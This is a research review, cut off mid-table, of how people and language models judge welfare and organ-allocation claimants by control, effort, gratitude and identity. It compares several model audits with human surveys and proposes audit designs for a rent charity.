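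The third judgment is different in kind. Mark did not cause the charity's shortage of money, so anyone who holds him responsible for missing the grant must already think that his drinking was a fair reason to choose Paul.

### Attribution theory and the human pattern

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory is the best-known account of how such judgments affect helping. It holds that people who see someone in trouble look for a cause and ask whether the person could have controlled it. They tend to feel sympathy, which leads them to help, if the cause was uncontrollable, but tend to feel anger and help less if it was controllable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites Rudolph and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of studies on helping and aggression as robust support for the theory.

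People judge the same condition differently depending on its cause. Baumberg Geiger cites an experiment by Weiner and colleagues on heart disease, which people generally regard as outside the patient's control. But people stigmatised a patient when they learned that smoking and drinking had caused the disease.

In Baumberg Geiger's own survey, dismissal for misconduct lowered claimants' scores by 2.0 points out of 10, and the survey found similar effects for disabled people. Scores were 1.8 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.0) when the description attributed back pain to the claimant's weight instead of a car accident, and 1.1 points lower when it attributed schizophrenia to drug use instead of trauma. A consistent work history raised a disabled claimant's score by only 0.4 points.

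Blame does not always reduce support for giving someone aid. In a nine-country survey that Baumberg Geiger also analysed, respondents were more likely to blame bad character for symptoms of schizophrenia than for symptoms of asthma. Yet they were 10 percentage points more likely to say that the person with schizophrenia should get disability benefits, probably because they thought schizophrenia was more serious.

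In attribution theory, emotion links the judgment of responsibility to the decision to help. We shouldn't assume that language models have this emotion, but they could still have learned the link between blame and help from text written by people who make it. If so, a model that assigns more responsibility should also give less.

### What models do with money

Lukk's results fit that prediction. Each bundle used to test causes held five requests, so an equal split of the $10,000 would have given each claimant $2,000.

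On average, the 14 models gave claimants with a structural cause, such as a car accident, $469 more (23 percent of an equal share) than those with a self-inflicted cause, such as a neglected engine. Claimants with a self-inflicted cause got $691 more (35 percent of a share) than those with a stigmatised cause, such as a drunk-driving crash. Within the stigmatised group, claimants who mentioned a step to put things right, such as counselling, got $795 more (40 percent of a share) than those who did not. By comparison, the racial gap in disguised bundles was about 5 percent.

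The victim of an accident got $1,160 more than a drunk driver who mentioned no change, which is the sum of the first two gaps. Models could have split the money equally, as they did when only the names differed, but the median model did so in only 3 percent of these bundles.

The direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. Across 14 models and three tasks, Lukk found only one exception, a difference of 0.03 rating points in Mistral Large that could easily be chance. The redemption figure, however, depends heavily on Grok 4.20, which gave repentant claimants an extra $3,508, several times as much as any other model. The average for the other 13 models is about $590, or 29 percent of a share.

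The figures above come from transparent bundles. Lukk also tried different instructions on a sample of disguised bundles. With the original instructions, the median model gave structural claimants in these bundles only $165 more than self-caused ones, and the reward for redemption was $100. These are medians from a smaller sample, so they are not strictly comparable with the averages above, but they suggest that blame counts for less when the stories differ in other ways, as they always do in real applications.

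#### Larger models made larger distinctions

Lukk gave each model a "deservingness alignment" score, which is the average of four gaps between causes, each measured in the ranking task and the allocation task and converted to Cohen's *d*. The scores ranged from 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Within each company's range, the larger model usually scored higher. Google's mid-sized Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.18, between Google's other two models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 1.30, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.09 and Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.06 and its mini version 0.70. One exception was OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which scored 1.13, above GPT-5.4, although Lukk placed it in the middle tier.

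Lukk took only the expected direction of each gap from survey research. The score rises as the gaps widen, with no upper limit based on human behaviour, so a model much harsher than the public would also score highly. A high score therefore does not mean that a model divides money as people would, and Lukk warns against treating the score as a measure of justice.

#### Blame or a forecast?

Models gave more to the repentant driver than to the unrepentant one, although both had crashed the same car while drunk. This suggests that models don't reduce aid only because claimants caused their own need. The repentant driver is in counselling, and so seems less likely to spend next month's rent on alcohol. Taking responsibility for the crash may also win the driver credit for good character.

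Results from the reworded instructions point to both explanations. When Lukk told models to consider who would benefit most from the money, the median gap between structural and self-caused need rose from $165 to $280, and the reward for redemption rose from $100 to $433. A purely backward-looking penalty should not have grown when the instructions emphasised benefit. When Lukk asked who was most deserving, the gap was $381 and the reward was $467. Asking about deservingness rather than benefit therefore added about $100 to the penalty for causing one's own need, but only $34 to the reward for redemption.

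### What models do with a kidney

Hosseini and colleagues separated the three judgments about responsibility and then asked the models for a decision. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations, since seven ran both with and without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each model answered as if it were a study participant, so that the researchers could compare its answers with people's answers in an earlier experiment.

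In the vignettes, two patients need the same kidney, and whoever does not get it is likely to die within a year. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour. Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, and the model is told that this can sometimes lead to kidney failure. In the first set, A has already received the kidney because of B's habit, and the model rates B's responsibility from 1 to 5.

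| Is Patient B responsible for … | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models | Change if B stopped: people | Change if B stopped: all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

All 19 configurations together averaged 4.43 on the behaviour itself, almost exactly the human figure. Reasoning models also matched people on the other two questions, while non-reasoning models were somewhat more lenient.

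The last two columns show the effect of B quitting smoking after the diagnosis. Among both people and models, quitting most affected how responsible B was judged to be for missing the transplant, and barely changed how responsible B was judged to be for the smoking. This pattern resembles the reward for redemption in Lukk's allocations.

#### The decision

The second set of vignettes removed most medical reasons to prefer Patient A. In every vignette, Patient B had quit, and a doctor expected B not to relapse and to have the same recovery and life expectancy as A. The choices were Patient A, Patient B or "decide randomly".

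People chose A 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for reasoning models and 24.7 percent for non-reasoning models. Across all configurations, models chose random allocation 82.6 percent of the time. Models also agreed more strongly than people did that it would be unfair to decide based on B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a 7-point scale. People averaged 3.9, almost neutral, so they were far from unanimous that fault should count.

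Hosseini and colleagues call this mismatch the judgment-consequence gap, because models judge responsibility much as people do but their judgments do not affect who gets the organ. A charity therefore could not predict how a model would treat Mark by asking it whether he was to blame.

The averages include some models that behaved very differently from each other. Llama 4 Scout, one of the 11 non-reasoning configurations, chose A almost every time and never chose the lottery, so it alone accounts for about nine of the group's 24.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of its answers, compared with only 3.2 percent for people.

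Models treated patients who smoked, drank heavily or used drugs about the same. In Lukk's audit, however, models gave much less to a drunk driver than to someone who had neglected a car. The results may differ because drunk driving endangers other people, while the patients mainly harmed themselves.

#### Knowing the risk

The researchers also varied what the patients had known. In one version, the patients knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out. In the third, neither they nor most of their community had easy access to the information. The answers below are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the human column averages all three versions because people barely distinguished between them.

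| Agreement that … | People | Models: patient knew | Models: no easy access |
|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| it is B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| deciding by B's behaviour is unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |

The models assigned little responsibility for kidney failure to a patient who did not know the dangers of smoking. Their ratings were three points lower than for a patient who knew, while the human averages differed by only 0.41. People gave surprisingly little weight to ignorance, perhaps because they did not believe that anyone could be unaware of the dangers of smoking.

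The table also shows that models do not always judge as people do. When patient B knew the risk, models' ratings of his responsibility for the kidney failure were close to the human average. When he had no easy access to that information, they judged him far more leniently than people did, so part of the gap in the decisions comes from the judgments. The clearest evidence for the judgment-consequence gap is therefore the version in which B knew, where models still chose A only 24.2 percent of the time. The figure fell to 7.5 percent when B had no easy access to the information.

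The researchers added versions in which a person or an AI system had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe. Models treated these patients much like those who had no access to the facts, and the source of the false advice made little difference. Hosseini and colleagues point out that accurate health information is unequally available, so a model that excuses ignorance gives more leniency to people from poorly informed communities.

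#### Extended thinking

Attribution theory predicts that people who are blamed more for their need get less help. Extended thinking increased blame without reducing help. In the seven models tested in both modes, switching it on raised ratings of responsibility by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 points for missing the transplant, on the 5-point scale. Yet the share of random choices also rose, from 81.5 to 88.0 percent.

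The second change came mainly from two of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from choosing A in 32.8 percent of cases to 1.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five models chose A in at most 5 percent of cases in either mode, so their rates could not have fallen much.

To find out why models chose the lottery, the researchers collected 450 written explanations or reasoning traces from five configurations. In 279 of these, the model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chosen the lottery. In 97 percent of those 279, the model acknowledged his responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment as the reason to set it aside. The researchers sorted the responses mostly by keyword search, and the reason a model writes may not be what produced its choice.

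Hosseini and colleagues interpret the pattern as a stable commitment to fair procedure, and argue that training against discriminatory output cannot fully explain it. Their main evidence is that the models call behaviour-based allocation unfair and give reasons. But a model trained to avoid discrimination might well learn to say the same things, so the experiment doesn't establish how the models came to behave this consistently.

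### The earlier kidney study

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, had found quite different results with nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. The team, which included all three researchers from the later study, gave the models 14 pairs of patients described by age, number of dependants and drinks per day before diagnosis. In three pairs, only the drinking differed.

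Models generally favoured the lighter drinker, as most people did. Most of the models chose a patient who had one drink a day over a patient who had two, but reversed that choice when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The preference for a patient who did not drink at all over one who did was much steadier.

People favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models followed the human preference only when the patients were otherwise identical. These models' choices also changed with the order of the questions.

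#### When one attribute decides everything

A second experiment varied patients' age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission), giving eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The 289 human respondents generally treated age as more important than drinking, but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer.

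Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the light drinker, even when that patient was 70 and had had cancer and the other was a healthy 30-year-old. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, in which other attributes count only when patients tie on the leading one.

However, which attribute a model puts first can depend on the set-up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, and reversed that order when they could not.

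In a third experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used cases that had divided human respondents. Models often favored the patient with fewer serious crimes regardless of child dependants or drinking, even where people weighed these factors against each other. A criminal record does not explain why someone's kidneys failed, so the models were penalizing past conduct in general rather than responsibility for the need.

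#### Few coin flips

The researchers then repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "flip a coin". People regularly chose it in nearly every pair, but models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models. Rewording the third option, for example as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

Models also answered more uniformly than people when they had to choose. Among people, 17.3 percent of answers went against the majority choice for the pair, while the models listed ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percent.

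### Why the findings conflict

The three studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the results. The same is true of comparing two letters that differ in more than one detail.

| | Lukk | Hosseini and colleagues | Dickerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | $10,000 for five people | One kidney | One kidney |
| Neutral option | Equal split | Random choice | Coin flip, in one experiment |
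| Did the conduct cause the need? | Yes | Possibly | Not stated |
| Future outlook | Not equalised | Equalised | Not equalised |
| Usual result | Less money for those at fault | Random choice | Kidney to the lighter drinker |

#### The lottery

Offering a lottery cannot explain much of the difference between the studies' results. Dickerson and colleagues offered one, labelled "flip a coin", and models mostly did not choose it. When Hosseini and colleagues tried that label on five of the models in their study, the share choosing the third option fell only from 79.3 to 73.5 percent. Labelling the option "decline to choose" lowered the share to 59.1 percent, which suggests that models favoured an equal chance and were not just avoiding the question. Lukk's models could also choose a neutral option, an equal split, but rarely did when the causes of need differed.

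#### Medical outlook

A better candidate explanation is the doctor's statement that B will not relapse and will live as long as A. Dickerson and colleagues included no such statement, so a model that prefers the lighter drinker may expect the kidney to last longer in that patient. They also didn't tell the models that drinking caused the disease, and one or two drinks a day is a mild habit, so blame is a weaker explanation for that preference than it first appears. Models in the same study also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add.

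Hosseini and colleagues say part of the difference arose because the earlier patients also differed in age, dependants and health, which gave models legitimate grounds to choose. That explanation does not apply to the three pairs that differed only in drinking, where models should have flipped a coin if they generally treated drinking as irrelevant.

A further experiment weakly supports the medical explanation. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the kidney with a hip operation. Smoking does not cause the underlying arthritis, but the text said that it raises the risk of infection and poor healing. Responsibility for the disease was much lower, at 1.75 out of 5 against 3.77 for kidneys, yet models chose the non-smoker slightly more often, in 23 percent of cases, up from 16 percent. Without extended thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random in every kidney case but picked the non-smoker in 85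 percent of the hip cases. But only a few models shifted like this, and the difference across all models was not statistically significant.

#### Whether past fault predicts future use

In the money study, the forecast is about whether aid will solve the problem. Someone who neglected one engine may neglect the next, and a driver with a drunk-driving charge may lose his licence and be unable to get to work even if the grant covers his rent. Nothing in Lukk's requests rules out these outcomes. The reward for redemption, and its growth when the instructions mentioned benefit, suggest that such expectations affect the amounts. But expectations may not explain the whole penalty, which grew even more when the instructions mentioned deservingness.

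#### Money and organs

Models may be more reluctant to punish fault when a life is at stake, but that cannot be the whole reason for the lotteries. They still mostly chose at random in the hip operation vignette, where nobody will die without the operation.

Money, unlike a kidney, can also be divided. Giving Mark $1,500 instead of an equal share of $2,000 is a mild penalty that still leaves him with most of the help. With a kidney, even a slight bias could deny the patient the organ entirely. A model might therefore have the same slight bias against blamed people in both cases but show it only when it can give them a little less. Neither study tested this, because Lukk included no all-or-nothing grant and Hosseini and colleagues included no divisible resource.

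#### Newer and older models

Model generation does not explain why the results for money and organs conflict, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are in both studies. Haiku scored 0.79 on Lukk's alignment measure, a clear penalty for fault, yet always chose a lottery between the kidney patients. Extended thinking cannot explain the difference either, because Haiku ran without it in Lukk's study and chose the kidney lottery with or without it. GPT-5.4 mini penalised fault in both studies, though much less consistently with kidneys.

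Capability seems to have opposite effects on the two tasks. Larger models made larger distinctions when dividing money, but in the collected explanations about kidneys, the most capable models chose at random 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the lightweight ones. A general trend towards harsher or kinder models would not produce both results.

The two kidney studies could still conflict partly because they tested different generations of models. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both. In the earlier study it put light drinkers first regardless of age and health, and in the later one its answers depended more than any other model's on how the researchers worded the lottery. Results from one shared model are too little evidence to settle whether generation matters. The newest models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026,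 so an agency choosing a model now cannot assume that it would behave the same way.

#### Earlier questions in the same session

The two kidney studies also differed in the earlier answers that models could see, though this difference has received less attention. Dickerson and colleagues began with pairs such as an 18-year-old and a 55-year-old, where models had a clear preference. Hosseini and colleagues presented 18 versions of a single dilemma, in which the patients differed only in culpable behaviour. Models may have a tendency to repeat their previous kind of answer, whether that was a firm choice or a lottery.

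When the researchers removed the history, the two studies' results became more similar. In the later study, random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. In the earlier one, some models began to flip coins. Among the pairs that differed only in drinking, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin in two, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. Asking the questions in a series may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. The results without a history are more relevant to an agency, whose system would normally process each file separately.

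### An experiment that would separate the causes

A single experiment could test most of these explanations together. It would start with two claimants who differ only in whether they caused their need, and vary three things independently:

- The resource: a kidney, a single grant that only one person can have, or a sum that the model may divide.
- The outlook: either not mentioned, or expressly the same for both claimants.
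- The neutral option: either allowed, as a lottery or an equal split, or ruled out.

That makes 12 versions. The same older and newer models would answer each version in a fresh session, and a sample of people would answer them too. Because models tend to give the same answer to the same text, the researchers would learn more from many different stories than from many repetitions of a few.

If the penalty for fault disappeared whenever the outlook was equal, models would be using fault mainly to predict outcomes. If the penalty appeared for the divisible sum but not for the single grant, the likely reason would be that a divisible sum allows a small penalty. A difference between the single grant and the kidney would suggest that the stakes matter. Adding a pair of patients who had both smoked, only one of whom a doctor expected to relapse, would measure the effect of a forecast with blame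 held equal.

A smaller version would need only one added sentence. Researchers could take the three pairs from the earlier kidney study that differed only in drinking and add the doctor's statement about relapse and life expectancy to half of the prompts. Similarly, the rent charity could state in half of the copies of Mark's letter that he has been sober for a year and has a new job. If the model still offered him less than Paul, who also has a new job, a worse forecast for Mark would no longer be a good explanation.

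## Attitude and reciprocity: gratitude, effort and past contribution

A year of sobriety and a new job would make Mark more likely to pay next month's rent. They would also show effort, which many people reward for its own sake. Effort can count twice under van Oorschot's definitions, since a man who applies for jobs does well on attitude because he is trying and on reciprocity because he may pay taxes next year.

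### Refusing a job offer

Suppose that, a month after the layoffs, Paul turns down a warehouse job that pays a third less than his old one. The charity's trustees could all disapprove for different reasons. One might say he is now prolonging his own need, which is a complaint about control. Another might find him choosy, which concerns attitude. A third might say he is passing up a chance to pay his way, which concerns reciprocity. The treasurer might doubt that he needs the grant if he could have had a wage.

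*The Deserving and the Undeserving* analyses how 44,387 people in 23 countries, nearly all of them European, judged refusals like Paul's. Each respondent was randomly given one of four descriptions of someone on unemployment benefit: a person in their fifties, a person in their early twenties, a single parent with a three-year-old, or a person with no such details. Respondents then said how much benefit this person should lose for each of three refusals: turning down a job because it paid much less than their last one, turning down a job because it needed much less education than they had, and refusing to do regular unpaid work in the local area. Across all cases, 27 percent of answers were to remove the whole benefit, 32 percent half, 20 percent a small part and 21 percent none.

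Respondents were harshest about the unpaid work, although doing it would not have ended anyone's unemployment. Control therefore explains this result poorly. Reciprocity explains it better, because the question described the work as something done in return for the benefit. Attitude, in the sense of compliance, also explains it better than control does.

The reaction also depended on who refused. Respondents generally punished young claimants more, and single parents less, than the unspecified person. The leniency towards single parents was about four times as large when the job paid badly as when it was undemanding, perhaps because a low wage also hurts the child. In Spain and Portugal, where youth unemployment was exceptionally high, respondents were on average stricter with older claimants than with young ones, possibly because they thought the young had little control over whether they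 found work.

### Separating gratitude from effort

Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2020), in the working paper *R.I.C.E*, proposed replacing the CARIN criteria with reciprocity, identity, control and effort. They dropped attitude. They also dropped need, arguing that people who could find work but choose not to are not truly in need, so a judgment about control already partly settles whether someone is in need.

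They separate effort from past contribution because the obligations run in opposite directions. People receiving help owe effort to those paying for it, while those paying now owe a debt to those who paid before. People often have one without the other. A school leaver may have paid in almost nothing but be desperate to start work, while someone with thirty years of contributions may have no intention of returning to work.

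The version that Knotz and colleagues published in 2021 restored need, which made five criteria and the acronym NICER. Both versions draw on the same experiments, which the researchers ran in late 2019 with 360 people in the United States and 400 in Germany, after an American pre-test. Each person read eight descriptions of an unemployed man aged 35 who had earned an average income, and chose what percentage of his former salary he should receive. Six details varied at random. The results for four of them were:

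| Criterion | Comparison | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Resigned voluntarily, rather than losing his job in a layoff | About 10 percentage points lower in both countries |
| Effort | Not looking for work, rather than applying for jobs | About 10 points lower in both countries |
| Reciprocity | Eight years of social security contributions, rather than one | Clearly higher in both countries; four years helped only in the United States |
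| Attitude | Thankful for generous aid, rather than seeing it as an entitlement earned through taxes | Very small; barely significant in the United States and not significant in Germany |

Knotz and colleagues conclude that people respond to action, not talk. The result for effort is convincing, but the one for gratitude is weaker than it looks. The ungrateful man believes he has earned his benefit "by paying taxes", which is a reminder of his contributions, so credit for having paid could have offset any irritation at his attitude. He is also right, in a sense, because workers pay towards unemployment insurance. Rent charities are different, and a tenant who claimed to be entitled to their money might make a worse impression.

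The respondents also read about the man's attitude in the same neutral prose as everything else, and nobody thanked them or shouted at them. A caseworker who opens an angry letter reads the anger in the writer's own words, and so does a model given the letter as input.

In both countries, the five new NICER criteria predicted the ratings better than the five old CARIN criteria did. But the CARIN version in this test left out job search, which van Oorschot would have counted under attitude or reciprocity. Job search was one of the two strongest predictors, so leaving it out was bound to make the fit worse. A fairer test is whether gratitude adds anything once effort is already in the analysis. It did not in Germany (p = 0.30), but it added a little in the United States (p = 0.02).

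### Two sentences against a stereotype

A short remark about effort can change people's views on welfare eligibility. Aarøe and Petersen (2014), in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Denmark. Each person read one of three descriptions of a man on social welfare. The first gave no other details. In the second, he had always worked, had lost his job through an injury at work and was keen to find another. In the third, he was clearly lazy and couldn't be bothered to look for a job. Respondents then said whether the eligibility requirements should be stricter for people like him.

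When the description of the man gave no details, Americans wanted stricter rules than Danes did. Americans were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness, and Danes with bad luck. Once respondents knew whether the man was unlucky or lazy, the difference between the countries disappeared. Respondents in both countries wanted to help the unlucky man and to be tough on the lazy one.

Aarøe and Petersen attribute this to the evolved system for detecting cheats, which they think overrides what people have learned from their own country's welfare system. However, their descriptions do not show which information had this effect, because the unlucky man has a blameless injury, a full work record and strong motivation, and so does well on control, past contribution and effort.

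People seem to rely on a stereotype when an applicant's file has no information about effort, and to drop it when the file does. If language models behave similarly, asking every applicant about their job search could reduce the influence of stereotypes, while leaving applicants to mention it in their letters could increase it. However, the experiment compared stereotypes about welfare recipients in general and did not test whether a work record protects a claimant from prejudice about race or nationality.

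### Officials and the clients they favour

Research on front-line officials pays more attention to whether a client is likely to succeed, because these officials have limited time and are judged by their results. *Breaking the rules, but for whom?* distinguishes three kinds of deservingness: "earned" (the client has worked for help), "needed" (the client is badly off) and "resource" (the client has good prospects). In its experiment, 58 professionals in Dutch social welfare teams made 424 judgments about whether they would break a rule to benefit a client. All three kinds of deservingness made them more willing to break it.

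Caseworkers can apply a programme rule less strictly to clients they think well of. If Paul's file lacked the required letter from his landlord, a caseworker who admired his job search might pay the grant anyway, but make Mark fetch the same letter before paying him. Both men could eventually receive the money, so comparing final awards would not reveal the unequal treatment.

Officials can also favour someone when allocating one resource but not another. In survey experiments reported in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (2022), Swedish employment officers gave more of their working time to jobseekers in greater need, but were no more likely to give them a place on a training programme. This may be because a caseworker's time seems like a response to need, while a training place seems like an investment that should pay off. A researcher who had measured only training places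 would have concluded that need did not matter to these officers.

### A language model answering as the public

Researchers have also asked language models to answer welfare questions as survey respondents. In one test, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini first wrote life histories for 1,009 invented Americans, whose age, income, ethnicity, politics and other traits roughly matched those of the population. It then answered the question from the 2014 experiment as each person, in separate requests for the lazy man and the unlucky one.

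Support for the unlucky man was higher by 61 percent of the scale's length, or about 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis found that this was close to the effect in human samples. Some individual answers were milder than the average suggests. Speaking as a 25-year-old man in rural North Carolina, the model somewhat disagreed with stricter rules even for the lazy recipient, and suggested that poor mental health or a lack of training might explain his lack of motivation.

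This is good evidence that the model can predict how Americans react to the two descriptions, but poor evidence of what it would do with Paul's and Mark's letters. A simulated respondent is accurate when it reproduces public opinion, including any unfairness in it, but a model deciding a case should apply the charity's criteria, whatever the public thinks. In addition, the question was about rules for a whole class of people, and a respondent could want to keep those rules generous while giving a particular man nothing.

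The description of the lazy man makes the task even easier because it says he is clearly lazy, which no applicant would write about himself. A model reading real letters would have to infer laziness from a gap in employment or a missing sentence about job search, and could easily get it wrong. GPT-4o-mini may also have learned the original experiment's result from its training data, since the experiment was published in 2014.

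A model that simulates people's responses well in one setting may not do so in another. Models' choices differed markedly from people's in both kidney studies, even though Hosseini and colleagues had asked their models to answer as study participants.

### Thanks, effort and tone in requests to models

There is much less evidence on how models that decide cases weigh attitude and reciprocity than on how they weigh control. Lukk kept gratitude constant by ending every request for aid with the same kind of thanks, and left past contributions implicit. The audit therefore cannot show whether a model would have given less to a claimant who did not say thank you, or more to one who had spent ten years caring for a parent.

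In one of the rent scenarios, the claimant lost his job after missing shifts because of his drinking. The version with redemption adds that he has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days. Lukk classes such statements under control, but Knotz and colleagues would class them under effort, because their definition of effort includes following a course of treatment. On that reading, the large effect of stated redemption suggests that models favor claimants who make an effort, although the redemption statement also expresses remorse and promises a better outcome.

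The nearest evidence on tone comes from medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how language models and clinicians respond to changes in a patient's gender or in the style or format of the case. The style changes altered the wording or tone but not the clinical content. Models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did in response to both gender and style.

Clinicians probably learn to look past the way a patient talks, and the models seem to have learned this less well. But the finding covers only how much the advice changed, and the change could be better or worse for the patient. A charity choosing between two eligible tenants also lacks the kind of medical standard that guides treatment decisions. Tone could have more influence on its choice, because nothing else separates the applicants.

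#### Whose letters sound ungrateful

Expressing gratitude in a letter is partly a skill. People who have worked in offices know that a request should open with context, stay calm and close with thanks. Someone who left school at 15 may be just as grateful but write three blunt lines. A model that rewarded the office worker's letter for its attitude would in practice be rewarding education and class.

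Polite requests in English rely on indirect phrases such as "I was wondering whether", so a second-language writer who doesn't know them may sound demanding. Disability can also make a letter less persuasive. Dyslexia affects spelling, depression can make a letter short and flat, and a brain injury can leave the events out of order. Applicants with disabilities may write the least persuasive letters even though they may have a stronger claim than most under rules that exempt people with serious conditions.

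Anger can also be informative. Marie Noon, the Michigan woman who went without Medicaid because of an error in the state's system, had good reason to be angry for months. An official who marked down a furious letter from someone in her position would be penalising the applicant for the agency's mistake.

Some evidence suggests that the way people write affects models' responses in ways that direct questions do not reveal. Lukk cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models expressed positive attitudes when asked about African Americans but made highly negative associations when only dialect indicated race. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful and less offensive, appeared to widen the gap. Asking a model whether it would hold bad grammar against an applicant is therefore unlikely to show whether it does.

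### An audit of tone, effort and contribution

The rent charity could test all of this with invented letters. It would start from 40 different stories, each about a tenant who lost a job in a layoff and owes a month's rent, and cross four cues:

| Cue | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tone | Thanks the charity; neither thanks nor complains; angry about the wait |
| Fluency | Standard English; spelling typical of dyslexia; grammar typical of a second-language writer |
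| Effort | Applies for five jobs a week; is not looking at present |
| Past contribution | Eight years of paid work; eight years caring for a disabled parent; eight years of military service; none mentioned |

That makes 72 versions of each story and 2,880 letters in total. The model would handle each letter in a fresh session, propose a grant of up to $1,000 and list any further documents required before payment. The lists would reveal the kind of favouritism seen in the Dutch experiment, where a sympathetic client is excused from a requirement that others have to meet.

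The letters would have to hold other facts constant. Every version would mention the same three-week wait, so that the angry letter contained no extra grievance. Every tenant would have the same savings and no other source of aid, since a reader might otherwise assume that a veteran could turn to a veterans' fund. Effort is harder to isolate because a tenant who is looking for work is also more likely to pay next month's rent. Guul, Pedersen and Petersen (2021), in *Creaming among Caseworkers*, dealt with a similar problem by varying clients' motivation and competence separately in cases they gave to 1,595 Danish caseworkers. The charity could instead state in half of the letters that a sister has agreed to cover the next three months' rent. If the model still gave less to tenants in those letters who were not looking for work, the risk of renewed arrears would not explain the difference.

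#### When the rules make a cue relevant

If an applicant's job search affects the model's decision, that is a fault only if the charity doesn't consider job search relevant. The model would therefore process every letter under three sets of instructions. The first would give no criteria. The second would give the charity's actual rules, which cover residence, income and the landlord's letter, and exclude all other criteria. The third would add to those rules a requirement that applicants look for work.

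If any of the four cues affects the model's decisions under the second set, the model has added a criterion of its own. Under the third, the model should respond strongly to job search and still ignore thanks, spelling and military service. The third set also guards against a misleading null result, because a model that ignores job search even when the rules require it to be considered is probably not reading the letters properly.

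If grants under one set of instructions had a standard deviation of $200, as in the earlier example with names, comparing the 960 thankful letters with the 960 angry ones would give a confidence interval of about $18 either way. The interval would be about $44 either way for testing whether anger reduces grants more for second-language writers than for fluent ones, because that comparison uses only 320 letters in each of four groups. The charity would need more stories to rule out a small extra penalty.

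People, including some caseworkers, should judge a sample of the same letters. The experiments in Germany and the United States suggest that the public cares a good deal about whether claimants look for work and hardly at all about whether they express thanks, but the respondents never read letters in claimants' own words.

A badly written letter might get a lower grant only because the model misunderstood it. To check, the charity could ask the model in a separate session to extract the rent owed, the income and the date of the eviction notice from each letter. It could also repeat the test with a standard form stating these facts attached to each letter. If the penalty for second-language grammar then disappeared, misreading would be the likely cause, and the charity could largely fix the problem by giving every applicant the form.

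## Identity: does it matter who the claimant is?

A standard form would give the model Mark's rent and income, but also his name and address, and perhaps his nationality. Those details can affect how much the people running the charity see him as one of their own, which is van Oorschot's identity criterion.

### Closeness, prejudice and legal protection

Suppose one of the trustees has lived in the town all her life and went to the same school as Paul. A third tenant, Daniel, owes the same rent but moved from the next county a year ago. The trustee may feel more obliged to Paul because she feels closer to him, without thinking any worse of people from the next county. Prejudice, by contrast, is a negative attitude towards a group, and people can hold it even against groups they are close to. For example, a trustee who grew up on a housing estate might be harder on its present tenants than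 her colleagues are.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on a fixed list of nine characteristics, including race (which covers nationality), sex, sexual orientation and disability. Class, homelessness and criminal records are not on the list, and regulations under the Act exclude alcohol addiction from the definition of disability. The charity would normally be breaking the law if it gave Daniel less because he was Nigerian, but probably not if it gave him less because he had once slept rough.

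A foreign surname can suggest distance, provoke prejudice and indicate a protected characteristic at once, so an audit that varies only the surname cannot separate the three.

### Immigrants and the "underclass" in human judgments

In *The inevitable deservingness gap* (2019), a Dutch vignette study of unemployment benefits, Tim Reeskens and Tom van der Meer found that people judged immigrants less deserving than natives, and that a good record on the other criteria did not close the gap. In Aarøe and Petersen's experiment, by contrast, two sentences about a man's work history were enough to remove the difference between American and Danish opinion. A good record seems to help a claimant less if the public regards them as an outsider.

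Class can matter more than race. De Vries, Reeves and Geiger (2022), in *Social class bias in welfare sanctioning judgements*, analysed the answers of 1,402 people in Britain. Each read about someone on unemployment benefit who seemed to be losing motivation and had just missed a second compulsory meeting. The claimant blamed a bad cold, a letter that never came or a late bus. The researchers varied the claimant's background at random:

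| Parents | Home | Agreed that benefits should stop for a time |
|---|---|---|
| Both architects | Suburban house | 58.4% |
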